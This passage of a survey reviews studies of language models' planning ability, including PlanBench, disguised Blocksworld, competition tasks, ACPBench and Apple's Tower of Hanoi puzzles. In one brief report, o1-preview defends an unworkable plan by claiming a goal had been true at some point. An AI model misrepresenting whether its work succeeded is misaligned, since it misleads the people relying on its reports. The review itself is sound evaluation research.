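| Claude 3 Opus | 48.2 | 59.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.7 | 54.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.3 | 62.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

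The best score on the plain version of Blocksworld rose from 1% to 63% in about two years, but no model in the table reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

For comparison, the 2023 study showed 50 people the rules and a solved example, then gave them one plain problem each. Thirty-nine (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. With only 50 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 87%, so Llama 3.1 came close to the human level on the plain version.

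The 2023 study's best-known figure is GPT-4's success rate of about 12%. That matches the average over all 16 combinations of problem set and prompt tested, seven of which used disguised names. On ordinary block problems in English, GPT-4 succeeded nearly three times as often.

Its plans were still often wrong in basic ways. When the researchers rechecked them, ignoring every precondition and every fact that an action makes false, about 39% still missed the goal. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved block problems, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6. Despite the improvement, they took this as a sign that such training has limited value.

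### What the drop does and doesn't show

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success the models had came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning". One of their experiments used LPG, a planner that can repair a draft plan. On plain problems, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. On Mystery problems, the figures were 16.1 and 15.8, so GPT-4's drafts no longer saved any steps. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports a more direct sign of memorised patterns. A language model trained specifically to plan produced no valid plans on obfuscated Blocksworld, and it tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the actions of the original domain.

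One objection is that people would find the disguised problems harder too. Most people can picture a hand lifting a block, but they would have to look up what "harmony" and "province" stand for at every step. The human baseline covers only the plain version, so we don't know how far people's scores would fall. A drop in a model's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model can't plan, because people who can plan might show a similar drop.

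A patient person could, however, write out a glossary, solve the problem in plain terms and translate the answer back. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the glossary in the prompt and suggested this method, and it solved 10% of the problems. If it could have combined translating with planning, it should have come close to the 35% it solved in the plain version. This is the best evidence in these studies that GPT-4's difficulty went beyond unfamiliar words. It shows that GPT-4 failed to combine the two abilities, though it may still have had some of each.

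Misleading words can also trigger safety filters. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no plans for Mystery Blocksworld because a filter blocked its output, apparently after classifying the prompts as dangerous. Random strings avoid this problem, but GPT-4 did no better with them than with misleading words, solving 2% of problems with one example and none without. However, a string of sixteen random characters is also harder to copy and track than a word.

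*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) later separated the effect of names from the difficulty of the problem more carefully, by renaming a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld while leaving the shortest plans unchanged. The tested language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with every term renamed. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. Malformed actions are mistakes in writing an action down, so some of the drop has little to do with choosing the right action. The model still kept more than half of its original score, whereas GPT-4 had lost nearly all of its own.

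Another objection is that the group did not optimise its prompts, and the scores depend heavily on them. Removing the solved example raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 23% to 40% on plain problems, and giving GPT-4 the problems in PDDL cut its score to between 12% and 18%. The standard one-example prompt also ends at a marker where the plan begins, so the model starts with its first action, with no room to work through the problem first.

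The group tried one prompt that asked GPT-4 to write out the state before and after each action. It barely changed the plain score, at 36%, but raised the Mystery score from 4% to 9%. The researchers dismissed the second change as insignificant, although it roughly doubled the number of solved problems. A better prompt might have raised the score further, so the published scores are best read as lower limits on what these models could do with the right prompt. On Mystery Blocksworld, though, a better prompt would have had to make an enormous difference for the models to do well. The group also points out that scores on a fixed public test can overstate general ability.

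### The first retest: o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. A fuller study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), added DeepSeek-R1. The group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, lists the scores of both models, which were tested without solved examples.

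| Test | Number of problems | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Random names | 600 | 37.3% | 25.8% |
| Longer plain problems | 110 | 23.6% | 53.6% |

The original set had become too easy. Both models scored above the human baseline on it, though the smaller o1-mini scored only 57%, less than Llama 3.1. The Mystery scores are a better test of the retrieval hypothesis, which predicts that models will fail on disguised problems. No earlier model had solved more than 10% of these, even with the glossary, but o1-preview solved more than half.

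The Mystery vocabulary had been public for over a year, so the researchers considered whether it might have been in o1-preview's training data. They tested the model with new random names, and it still solved 37% of the problems. The prompt format also changed, so the further drop from 53% isn't purely an effect of the names. The researchers accepted that o1 was a new kind of system, calling it an approximate reasoner and its predecessors approximate retrievers. It still lost almost half its score when the names changed, so it was not working from the rules alone.

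Other groups reported similar strengths and limits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, tested o1 on domains with many constraints and praised o1-preview's ability to follow them and evaluate its own work. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-R1 handled changed names well when translating problems into PDDL for a conventional solver. When it planned by itself and got stuck, it tried to imitate the example in the prompt. This suggests that R1 could read disguised descriptions well enough but struggled to use them over many steps.

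### Longer and unsolvable problems

The longer problems have 6 to 20 blocks and need at least 20 actions. o1-preview solved 24% of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions. A constant error rate per action would not explain such a low score. Even if every short problem had needed only two actions, the model's 97.8% success rate on them would imply about 64% success on 40-action plans at the same error rate per action. Either the error rate rose as the problems grew, or something else lowered the score.

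One possible explanation for o1-preview's low score is a limit on its reasoning tokens. The number it used levelled off on harder problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which might have lowered the model's maximum performance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% on the same 110 problems, so the low score was not common to all reasoning models of that generation.

The researchers made 100 ordinary problems unsolvable by adding a goal that conflicted with the existing ones, such as requiring block d to be on block c while c is on d. o1-preview correctly said that no plan existed in 27% of cases. In 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, which the researchers marked as wrong, and in 54% it gave a full plan that could not work. In one case it defended such a plan by arguing that one of the goals had been true at some point during the plan. Earlier models had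 hardly ever recognised that a problem was unsolvable.

With random names, o1-preview labeled 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones, so the label gave very little information about whether a problem could be solved. The prompt may have contributed to the failures, since its instructions were to find a plan and provide nothing else. The model had to break them to report that a problem was impossible.

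### Cost and the case for an outside checker

In 2024, running 100 problems cost about $42 with o1-preview, $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Valmeekam and colleagues compared these models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, which solved all 600 problems in each of the three versions. It took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, at practically no cost. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on plain problems and 111 seconds on those with random names, roughly 150 to 420 times as long as Fast Downward, and it didn't guarantee that its plans were correct.

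The comparison is fair for people who already have their problem written in PDDL. Most people who want a plan don't, and Fast Downward, a classical planner, can't read a request in English. The researchers respond that a cheap language model could translate the request into PDDL and Fast Downward could then find the plan.

One recommended approach to problems that are hard to describe fully in PDDL is LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model proposes plans and outside programs check them. In Kambhampati and colleagues' version, different checkers can test different requirements. The language model can also translate a plan into the format a checker needs, help a user fill in missing details of a request, and draft the rules of a domain for a human expert to correct.

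The 2023 study had already tried a simple form of this with GPT-4 and VAL. It took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain, gave the model VAL's list of faults, and allowed up to 15 rounds of correction. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems, after 3.7 rounds on average, and 35 of the Logistics problems. If the 50 were typical of its failures, the loop would have raised GPT-4's overall Blocksworld score from 34% to about 88%. Some of that gain might come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 with the loop, because it usually couldn't turn even exact criticism into a better plan.

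In a 2025 study, Valmeekam and colleagues again argued for such systems, this time with reasoning models. They concluded that accuracy alone is a misleading measure because these models' costs are high and unpredictable, and that other ways of using extra computation could do as well for the same money. They also found that o1 improved when they made it part of a larger system.

These experiments show that outside checking can help a weak planner, but they don't test it on the tasks where the group says it is most needed. Blocksworld and Logistics have complete PDDL descriptions, so Fast Downward could have solved the problems without a language model. In a task without such a description, the checkers could accept a plan that breaks a requirement they weren't given.

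## Planning tests checked by a program: the models of 2025 and 2026

Once reasoning models could solve 99% of problems with three to five blocks, researchers needed harder ones. Corrêa and colleagues turned to the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which conventional planning programs compete, and gave language models and planners the same tasks. The best language model solved more of them than the best planner. This is the main reason to think the general claim that language models can't plan is out of date, although the lead is small and depends on the choice of domains.

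### 360 new competition tasks

The tasks come from eight domains in the competition's Learning Track. The competition's own tasks were already public, so the researchers generated 45 new ones per domain, with a similar range of sizes. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench's longer problems have at most 20. The longest plan that a reference planner found, for an elevator with hundreds of passengers, has 1,438 actions.

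Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains, which showed the format but not how to solve the task. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, the validator that PlanBench used, checked every plan.

Of the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are dated less than four months apart, in April and August 2025. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so most of GPT-5's improvement over it probably comes from reasoning training.

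Several of the valid plans had more than 500 actions. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each action right, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of its 500-action plans would be valid. At 99.9%, about 61% would be valid. The models that wrote these plans must therefore have made very few errors per action, or corrected their errors before answering.

### Whether the best model beats the planners

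In the first version of the study, from November 2025, the newest models were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only planner was LAMA, a strong program from 2010, which the researchers stopped at its first valid plan. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA 204, so the paper called them competitive. The later version adds a planner that solved 234 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245. The near tie in the first version was therefore partly due to the choice of planner.

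Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small enough to be chance, so the two are about level on this test. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so the comparison depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. If there are *d* of these, the standard error of the lead (the typical size of its chance variation) is about √*d*. The lead would be at least twice its standard error only if *d* were 30 or less. GPT-5 and LAMA differed on at least 99 tasks, judging by their domain totals alone. If Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best planner differed on a similar number, the standard error is about 10, and a larger set of such tasks might show anything from Gemini 9 tasks behind to Gemini 31 ahead. Developers have released stronger models since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its score probably underestimates what language models can now do.

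The choice of domains affects the results more than chance does. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, as reported in the first version of the study. "Disguised" means that random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
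| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on another planet | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 21 |

Excluding Childsnack and Spanner, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. Choosing different domains from the competition's many could have made either system look clearly better than the other.

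Spanner suits a language model unusually well. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at a gate at the far end, and each spanner works only once. The solution is to pick up every spanner on the way. The plans can be very long, but they repeat the same few actions. LAMA guides its search by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, and the estimate ignores every fact that an action makes false. Under this estimate, spanners are reusable and one seems to be enough, so LAMA can move the worker past spanners that the worker can't go back for. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks, some with hundreds of spanners.

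In Rovers, a plan has to satisfy many small conditions at once. A rover must recalibrate its camera after each picture and empty its store before taking another sample, and the plan must divide the work among up to 29 rovers. GPT-5 solved 14 of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6.

Slightly older models had a similar weakness. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, ran nine models on 93 problems from past competitions and compared them with the planner Fast Downward, which had ten minutes per problem. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward solved 97.85%. Both models solved every block and elevator problem. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks and must track which glasses are clean and what it is holding, o1 solved 4 of 14 problems and Claude solved 1. Claude's Barman plans averaged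 100 actions, but on average only the first 21 could be carried out before one broke a rule. In Tidybot, where robots clear up a cluttered house, no model solved more than 1 of 19 problems, while Fast Downward solved 17. o1 often concluded that a Tidybot problem had no solution.

These problems had been public for at least a decade. Goebel and Zips suspected that the models had seen the elevator domain in training, because even models without reasoning training did well on it. Contamination could explain the high scores in familiar domains, but not why the same models failed on Barman and Tidybot, which were also public.

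### Disguised names

LAMA solved 204 tasks with or without the disguise. The language models lost very different shares of their scores:

| Model | Standard names | Random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

In 2024, o1-preview lost more than 60% of its score on far easier problems when random strings replaced the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks disguised in this way than GPT-5 solved with ordinary names. The retrieval hypothesis predicts failure on disguised tasks, so this result is strong evidence against it as a general account of how such models plan.

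Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains under their disguises. All eight are old and famous, so a defender of that hypothesis could argue that the model used methods it already knew. If that had kept its score up, it should have lost more tasks in the four domains it didn't recognise, but it lost seven in each group. Fourteen tasks are too few to rule out some benefit from recognition. Still, to recognise Blocksworld from a page of random strings, a model has to work out what the rules do, which is much of what the disguise was meant to test.

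A small overall loss can also include large changes in individual domains. With random names, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 23 more tasks across four of the domains and 32 fewer across the other four. In Blocksworld it solved 28 tasks instead of 21, level with LAMA. Random strings don't make a task any easier, so the gains must come from chance or from the model working differently. It used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, which might have helped in some domains. Because the model attempted each task only once, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

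In the October 2026 study by Debnath and colleagues, renaming the terms in Blocksworld cut a model's success rate from 67.5% to 40%, which seems to show a much greater dependence on names. The researchers measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan and found that a standard planning formula predicts this length well. The formula takes the earliest stage at which each unmet goal could be reached if actions never made anything false, then adds these stages together. Its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with their true plan lengths across three domains.

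The design of the renaming experiment is sound, but the models are old and had little room to write out their reasoning. The experiment used 40 problems and Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. A side test added the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. All four models had a limit of 2,048 output tokens and were prompted to give only the final actions. None of them solved any Logistics problems.

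Qwen 2.5-72B also solved only 30% of the ordinary block problems in the side test, compared with 67.5% in the renaming experiment. This gap is larger than the effect of renaming, and may be because the renaming experiment used only problems that a short search could solve. The researchers draw no conclusions about frontier models from these tests, but their introduction cites the 2023 PlanBench paper for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems. Bowman criticized this practice of citing results from older models as evidence about current ones in 2021.

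### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find a shortest plan. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they reported that the length of its plans tracked the theoretical minimum with "near-perfect precision" on problems that classical planners failed to solve.

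They could calculate the minimum because of how they built the problems. In most of them, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions. The shortest plan moves everything above those blocks to the table, at two actions per block, and then stacks the goal blocks in order, at two actions for each one after the first. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the minimum is

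2 × (sum of depth(*b*) over all *b* in *T*) + 2 × (|*T*| − 1).

In one example, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks above it and block 16 has three, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

The formula also shows why these problems are easier than they look. Shortest plans are hard to find in general because clearing one tower can help or hinder work on another. Here the towers don't interact, so a model that follows the obvious method without wasting a move gets the shortest plan and never has to choose between alternatives. It needs very little search, but it must work out the towers from the prompt's shuffled list of which block is on which, and then keep its place accurately through hundreds of moves.

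Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. But across the whole series, in which the number of goal blocks grew, it produced a valid plan for about 58% of problems and a shortest plan for only 21%. So about a third of its valid plans were as short as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model moves from "perfect optimality to complete failure". The other valid plans may have been only slightly too long.

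When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, which made the order of clearing matter, the model still found valid plans for about 58% of the problems. It found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model has one efficient method and uses a cruder one when that method doesn't apply.

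They also rewrote the block problems as problems about moving the nodes of a graph. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, though it began to fail at a smaller size, around 90 goal blocks. They take this as evidence that the model can reason without help from familiar words. The graph version disguises the problem less than random strings do, because its prompt uses meaningful terms such as "leaf", "parent" and "detach", and states each rule explicitly.

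The comparison with classical planners was uneven. The researchers gave the planners 60 seconds per problem, where Corrêa and colleagues had allowed 30 minutes. Under that limit, a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved no problems, and LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25 goal blocks. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the shortest plan, so a 750-action plan would take some 35,000 tokens, or about six minutes at 100 tokens a second. The planners are also general programs with no built-in knowledge of blocks, and a short program written for these problems could apply the formula's method almost instantly.

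The steady rate of 47 tokens per action is perhaps the more informative finding. It is consistent with the model working through the problem one move at a time, as the theory of written steps would suggest. Summaries of the model's working also list the blocks to remove from each tower. Its failures cluster at high token counts, so some may come from the length of the working rather than the logic of the problem.

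### Cost compared with a planner

The planner LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics-card memory. Corrêa and colleagues describe language models as orders of magnitude less efficient than planners.

The gap in cost is narrower. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100 and the DeepSeek-R1 experiments about $9. If these totals cover both versions of the 360 tasks, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per task and DeepSeek-R1 a little over 1 cent. In 2024, o1-preview cost about 42 cents per problem with at most five blocks. A processor core with 8 GiB of memory rents for roughly 10 cents an hour or less, so a task that used LAMA's full 30 minutes would cost about 5 cents. LAMA is still hundreds of times cheaper on tasks it solves in seconds.

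GPT-5 answered every task within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10. DeepSeek-R1 took longer than 30 minutes on a few disguised tasks and got all of those wrong. A planner remains the obvious first choice for a task already written in PDDL, except in a domain like Spanner where its estimates are misleading.

### Long valid plans and failed component questions

A planning program repeatedly answers smaller questions, such as which actions are possible now and what each one would change. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) found in *ACPBench Hard* that language models often can't answer such questions, though one would expect a system that writes valid plans with hundreds of actions to do so easily. They wrote 1,040 questions of eight kinds in 13 domains and used programs to check the answers. The table gives the percentage correct for four of their 15 models. GPT OSS 120B is an open reasoning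 model from OpenAI.

| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | 25 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| List everything that one action changes | 78 | 89 | 77 | 79 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 24 | 68 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Find the first impossible action in a sequence | 62 | 26 | 53 | 70 |
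| Remove one or two unneeded actions from a plan | 54 | 46 | 52 | 5 |
| Name a fact that every valid plan must make true | 29 | 56 | 20 | 49 |
| Name a first action that starts a shortest plan | 55 | 80 | 36 | 78 |

Most scores are below 65%, and Kokel and colleagues conclude that models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying which actions are possible. They still apply this conclusion to "current frontier" models in the version published at a 2026 conference, although o1-preview dates from September 2024 and they tested neither GPT-5 nor any Gemini model.

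DeepSeek-R1 took both tests, so it offers the most direct comparison. It wrote valid plans for 157 of the 360 competition tasks but listed the possible actions correctly only 5% of the time. The low score is probably due mainly to the length limit. Kokel and colleagues capped output at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the two GPT OSS models, and DeepSeek-R1 routinely writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers. It did worse than DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't write such long working, on six of the eight kinds of question. Being cut off before the answer would produce this pattern, whereas reasoning training is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at reading a list of facts.

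The scoring is also strict. A model gets credit for listing the possible actions only if it names all of them and no others. If a state has eight possible actions and a model identifies each one 90% of the time, it lists all eight only 43% of the time, which is about o1-preview's score. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57%. On questions that asked for the position of the first impossible action, o1-preview scored 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one, in either direction. About 90% of its answers were therefore right or off by one, so the score mostly measures how well it counted.

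Even with generous limits and scoring, the questions require more than making a plan does, like listing every available action or naming something that no plan could ever reach. A model that has found a workable method, such as clearing each tower in turn, needs to check only the action it is about to take. A planner that searches systematically does need the full list, because a missing action could be the one that leads to the goal. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models would be unreliable components of a conventional planner, the use Kokel and colleagues had in mind, but weaker evidence about whether the models can plan by themselves.

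Models can also do well in domains that a simple method can solve and badly in domains without one. That would explain why GPT-5 solved every Spanner task but fewer than a third of the Rovers tasks. The length of a plan doesn't show whether a simple method produced it, since a 500-action plan may just repeat the same four actions.

Scores also depend on whether the problem is given in English, PDDL or both. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 39% on the eight kinds of question in English and 47% when the prompt also included the PDDL files. GPT-4, by contrast, had done much worse on PlanBench with PDDL than with English. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models PDDL, which may have helped the newer ones.

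### Tasks with no solution

The competition-task study counts only valid plans, so it does not show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would notice that a task had no valid plan. o1-preview noticed this in only 27% of unsolvable tasks, though its prompt had told it to provide only a plan.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) allowed models to answer "unsolvable". It described 50 tasks in English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a PDDL version that the models never saw. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Across all the combinations, models recognised the impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. They also hardly ever called a solvable task impossible, so they almost always answered as if a plan existed.

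Elaborate prompts, such as those that made the model explore several lines of reasoning or criticise its own draft, used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did not clearly improve results. The choice of model affected success more than the choice of prompt. The researchers tested four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and by then old, so the low rate of recognition may not hold for the best systems of late 2026.

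The same study also let models act one step at a time and inspect the state between actions. An action that broke a rule ended the attempt. The best success rate fell to 40%, even though this setup is in principle no harder than writing a whole plan in advance, because a model could still write the plan first and then carry it out. The models changed the state much more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

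## Puzzles made harder one step at a time

Competition tasks differ from one another in many ways at once, so a failure on one rarely shows what made it hard. A simpler design keeps the rules of one puzzle fixed, makes the puzzle larger one unit at a time, and records where accuracy falls. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used this design and drew wide press coverage and several rebuttals. It reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain puzzle size. Whether the collapse reflects weak planning depends on whether the models failed to find a plan or found one and then made mistakes carrying it out.

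### Apple's four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

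| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line with one gap | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their agents across in a small boat | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
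| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one in a set order | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on against the same model with it off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also ran o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each of the main models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move.

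On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought until near the size where accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. This shortening was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well such models can use extra computation.

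Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. They found this surprising, because following a method should take much less work than discovering one. For the Tower of Hanoi, however, the result suggests that the models already had a method. The recursive solution is in many textbooks, so the prompt probably told them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping to rule this out, but the method they supplied there was to try each legal move and backtrack from dead ends. The models still had to search for a solution, so only the Hanoi test separates carrying out a plan from finding one.

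### Output limits and slips

A complete solution for ten disks lists 1,023 moves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, objected that models were running into limits on output length. One model had stopped partway through a solution "to avoid making this too long".

The arithmetic doesn't support this objection at the sizes where most models began to fail. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Most models failed by nine, where the list of moves takes about 5,000 tokens. In his first version, Lawsen had assumed that models wrote out the whole list again at every step. In the corrected version, he concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. Some answers probably did end that way, but a model that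 stops early leaves moves out, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They accepted the objection for the largest puzzles and left out everything above 12 disks in their revised paper.

Occasional slips explain the Hanoi results better. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. If its chance of an error was the same at every move, that chance was about 0.67%, which would give success rates of 81% with five disks, 43% with seven and 3% with nine. A graph of these rates against the number of disks looks like a collapse, but the error rate per move stays the same while each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Slips would also explain why the first error comes so early in long solutions, since at a fixed error rate its likely position doesn't depend on how many moves remain.

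Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, and the model still failed with eight disks. That rules out unlucky random picks as the main cause, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong. A better reason to doubt a fixed error rate is that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with 10.

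In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from Spain's national research council, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the output limit caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The output limit therefore can't be the main cause. Slips remain a possible cause, because one wrong move in any request still ruined the whole solution.

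It isn't clear how much better people would do. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that agreed with Apple, acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### Crossings with no solution

The objection about River Crossing is correct. The puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs if the boat holds two people, and at most five if it holds three. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with four or more pairs, so the puzzles with six or more were impossible, and they counted every attempt at them as a failure. Their revised paper drops these cases.

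Even without the unsolvable puzzles, the models that Apple tested did poorly at river crossing, mostly failing with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves, and Claude typically broke a rule around the fourth, although it was almost perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Neither output limits nor a small error rate per move can explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few crossing puzzles of this size in training.

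Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, so the early failure was a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models in general. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back to fetch another, and so on until everyone is over. This method takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent.

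Gemini did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, and its success rate was lowest with five pairs. It also used the most tokens on these puzzles, which are short but have very few valid solutions, and no such routine solves them. So even with the impossible cases removed, Gemini still had trouble finding a plan.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so no model could have listed it within Apple's limit.

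This shows that the models could state the method. It doesn't show that they could carry it out, since a computer would run the program, or that they devised it themselves, since the program is a standard exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide the step-by-step reasoning they wanted to measure, much as software would defeat the purpose of an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair defence of the test, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion, because making a slip partway through a correct procedure is a different problem from not knowing where to start.

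Lawsen also complains that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves" although the simulator accepted any valid one. The harder request may have lowered scores. The prompt printed in the revised paper asks only for "the sequence of moves".

### Carrying out a plan supplied in advance

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how well models execute a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The model then received words from the dictionary and had to keep a running total of their numbers. If "drive" is 14 and "alone" is −30, the total after both is −16. The words supplied determine each step, so the model only has to look up each number and add it.

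They also turned the compounding-error argument around to ask how long a task a model can manage. If errors are independent and never corrected, a model with step accuracy *p* reaches a success rate of *s* on tasks of length

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If the target success rate is one half, raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% doubles *H* from 69 steps to 138, although a gain of half a percentage point looks like almost no progress on a test that scores single steps.

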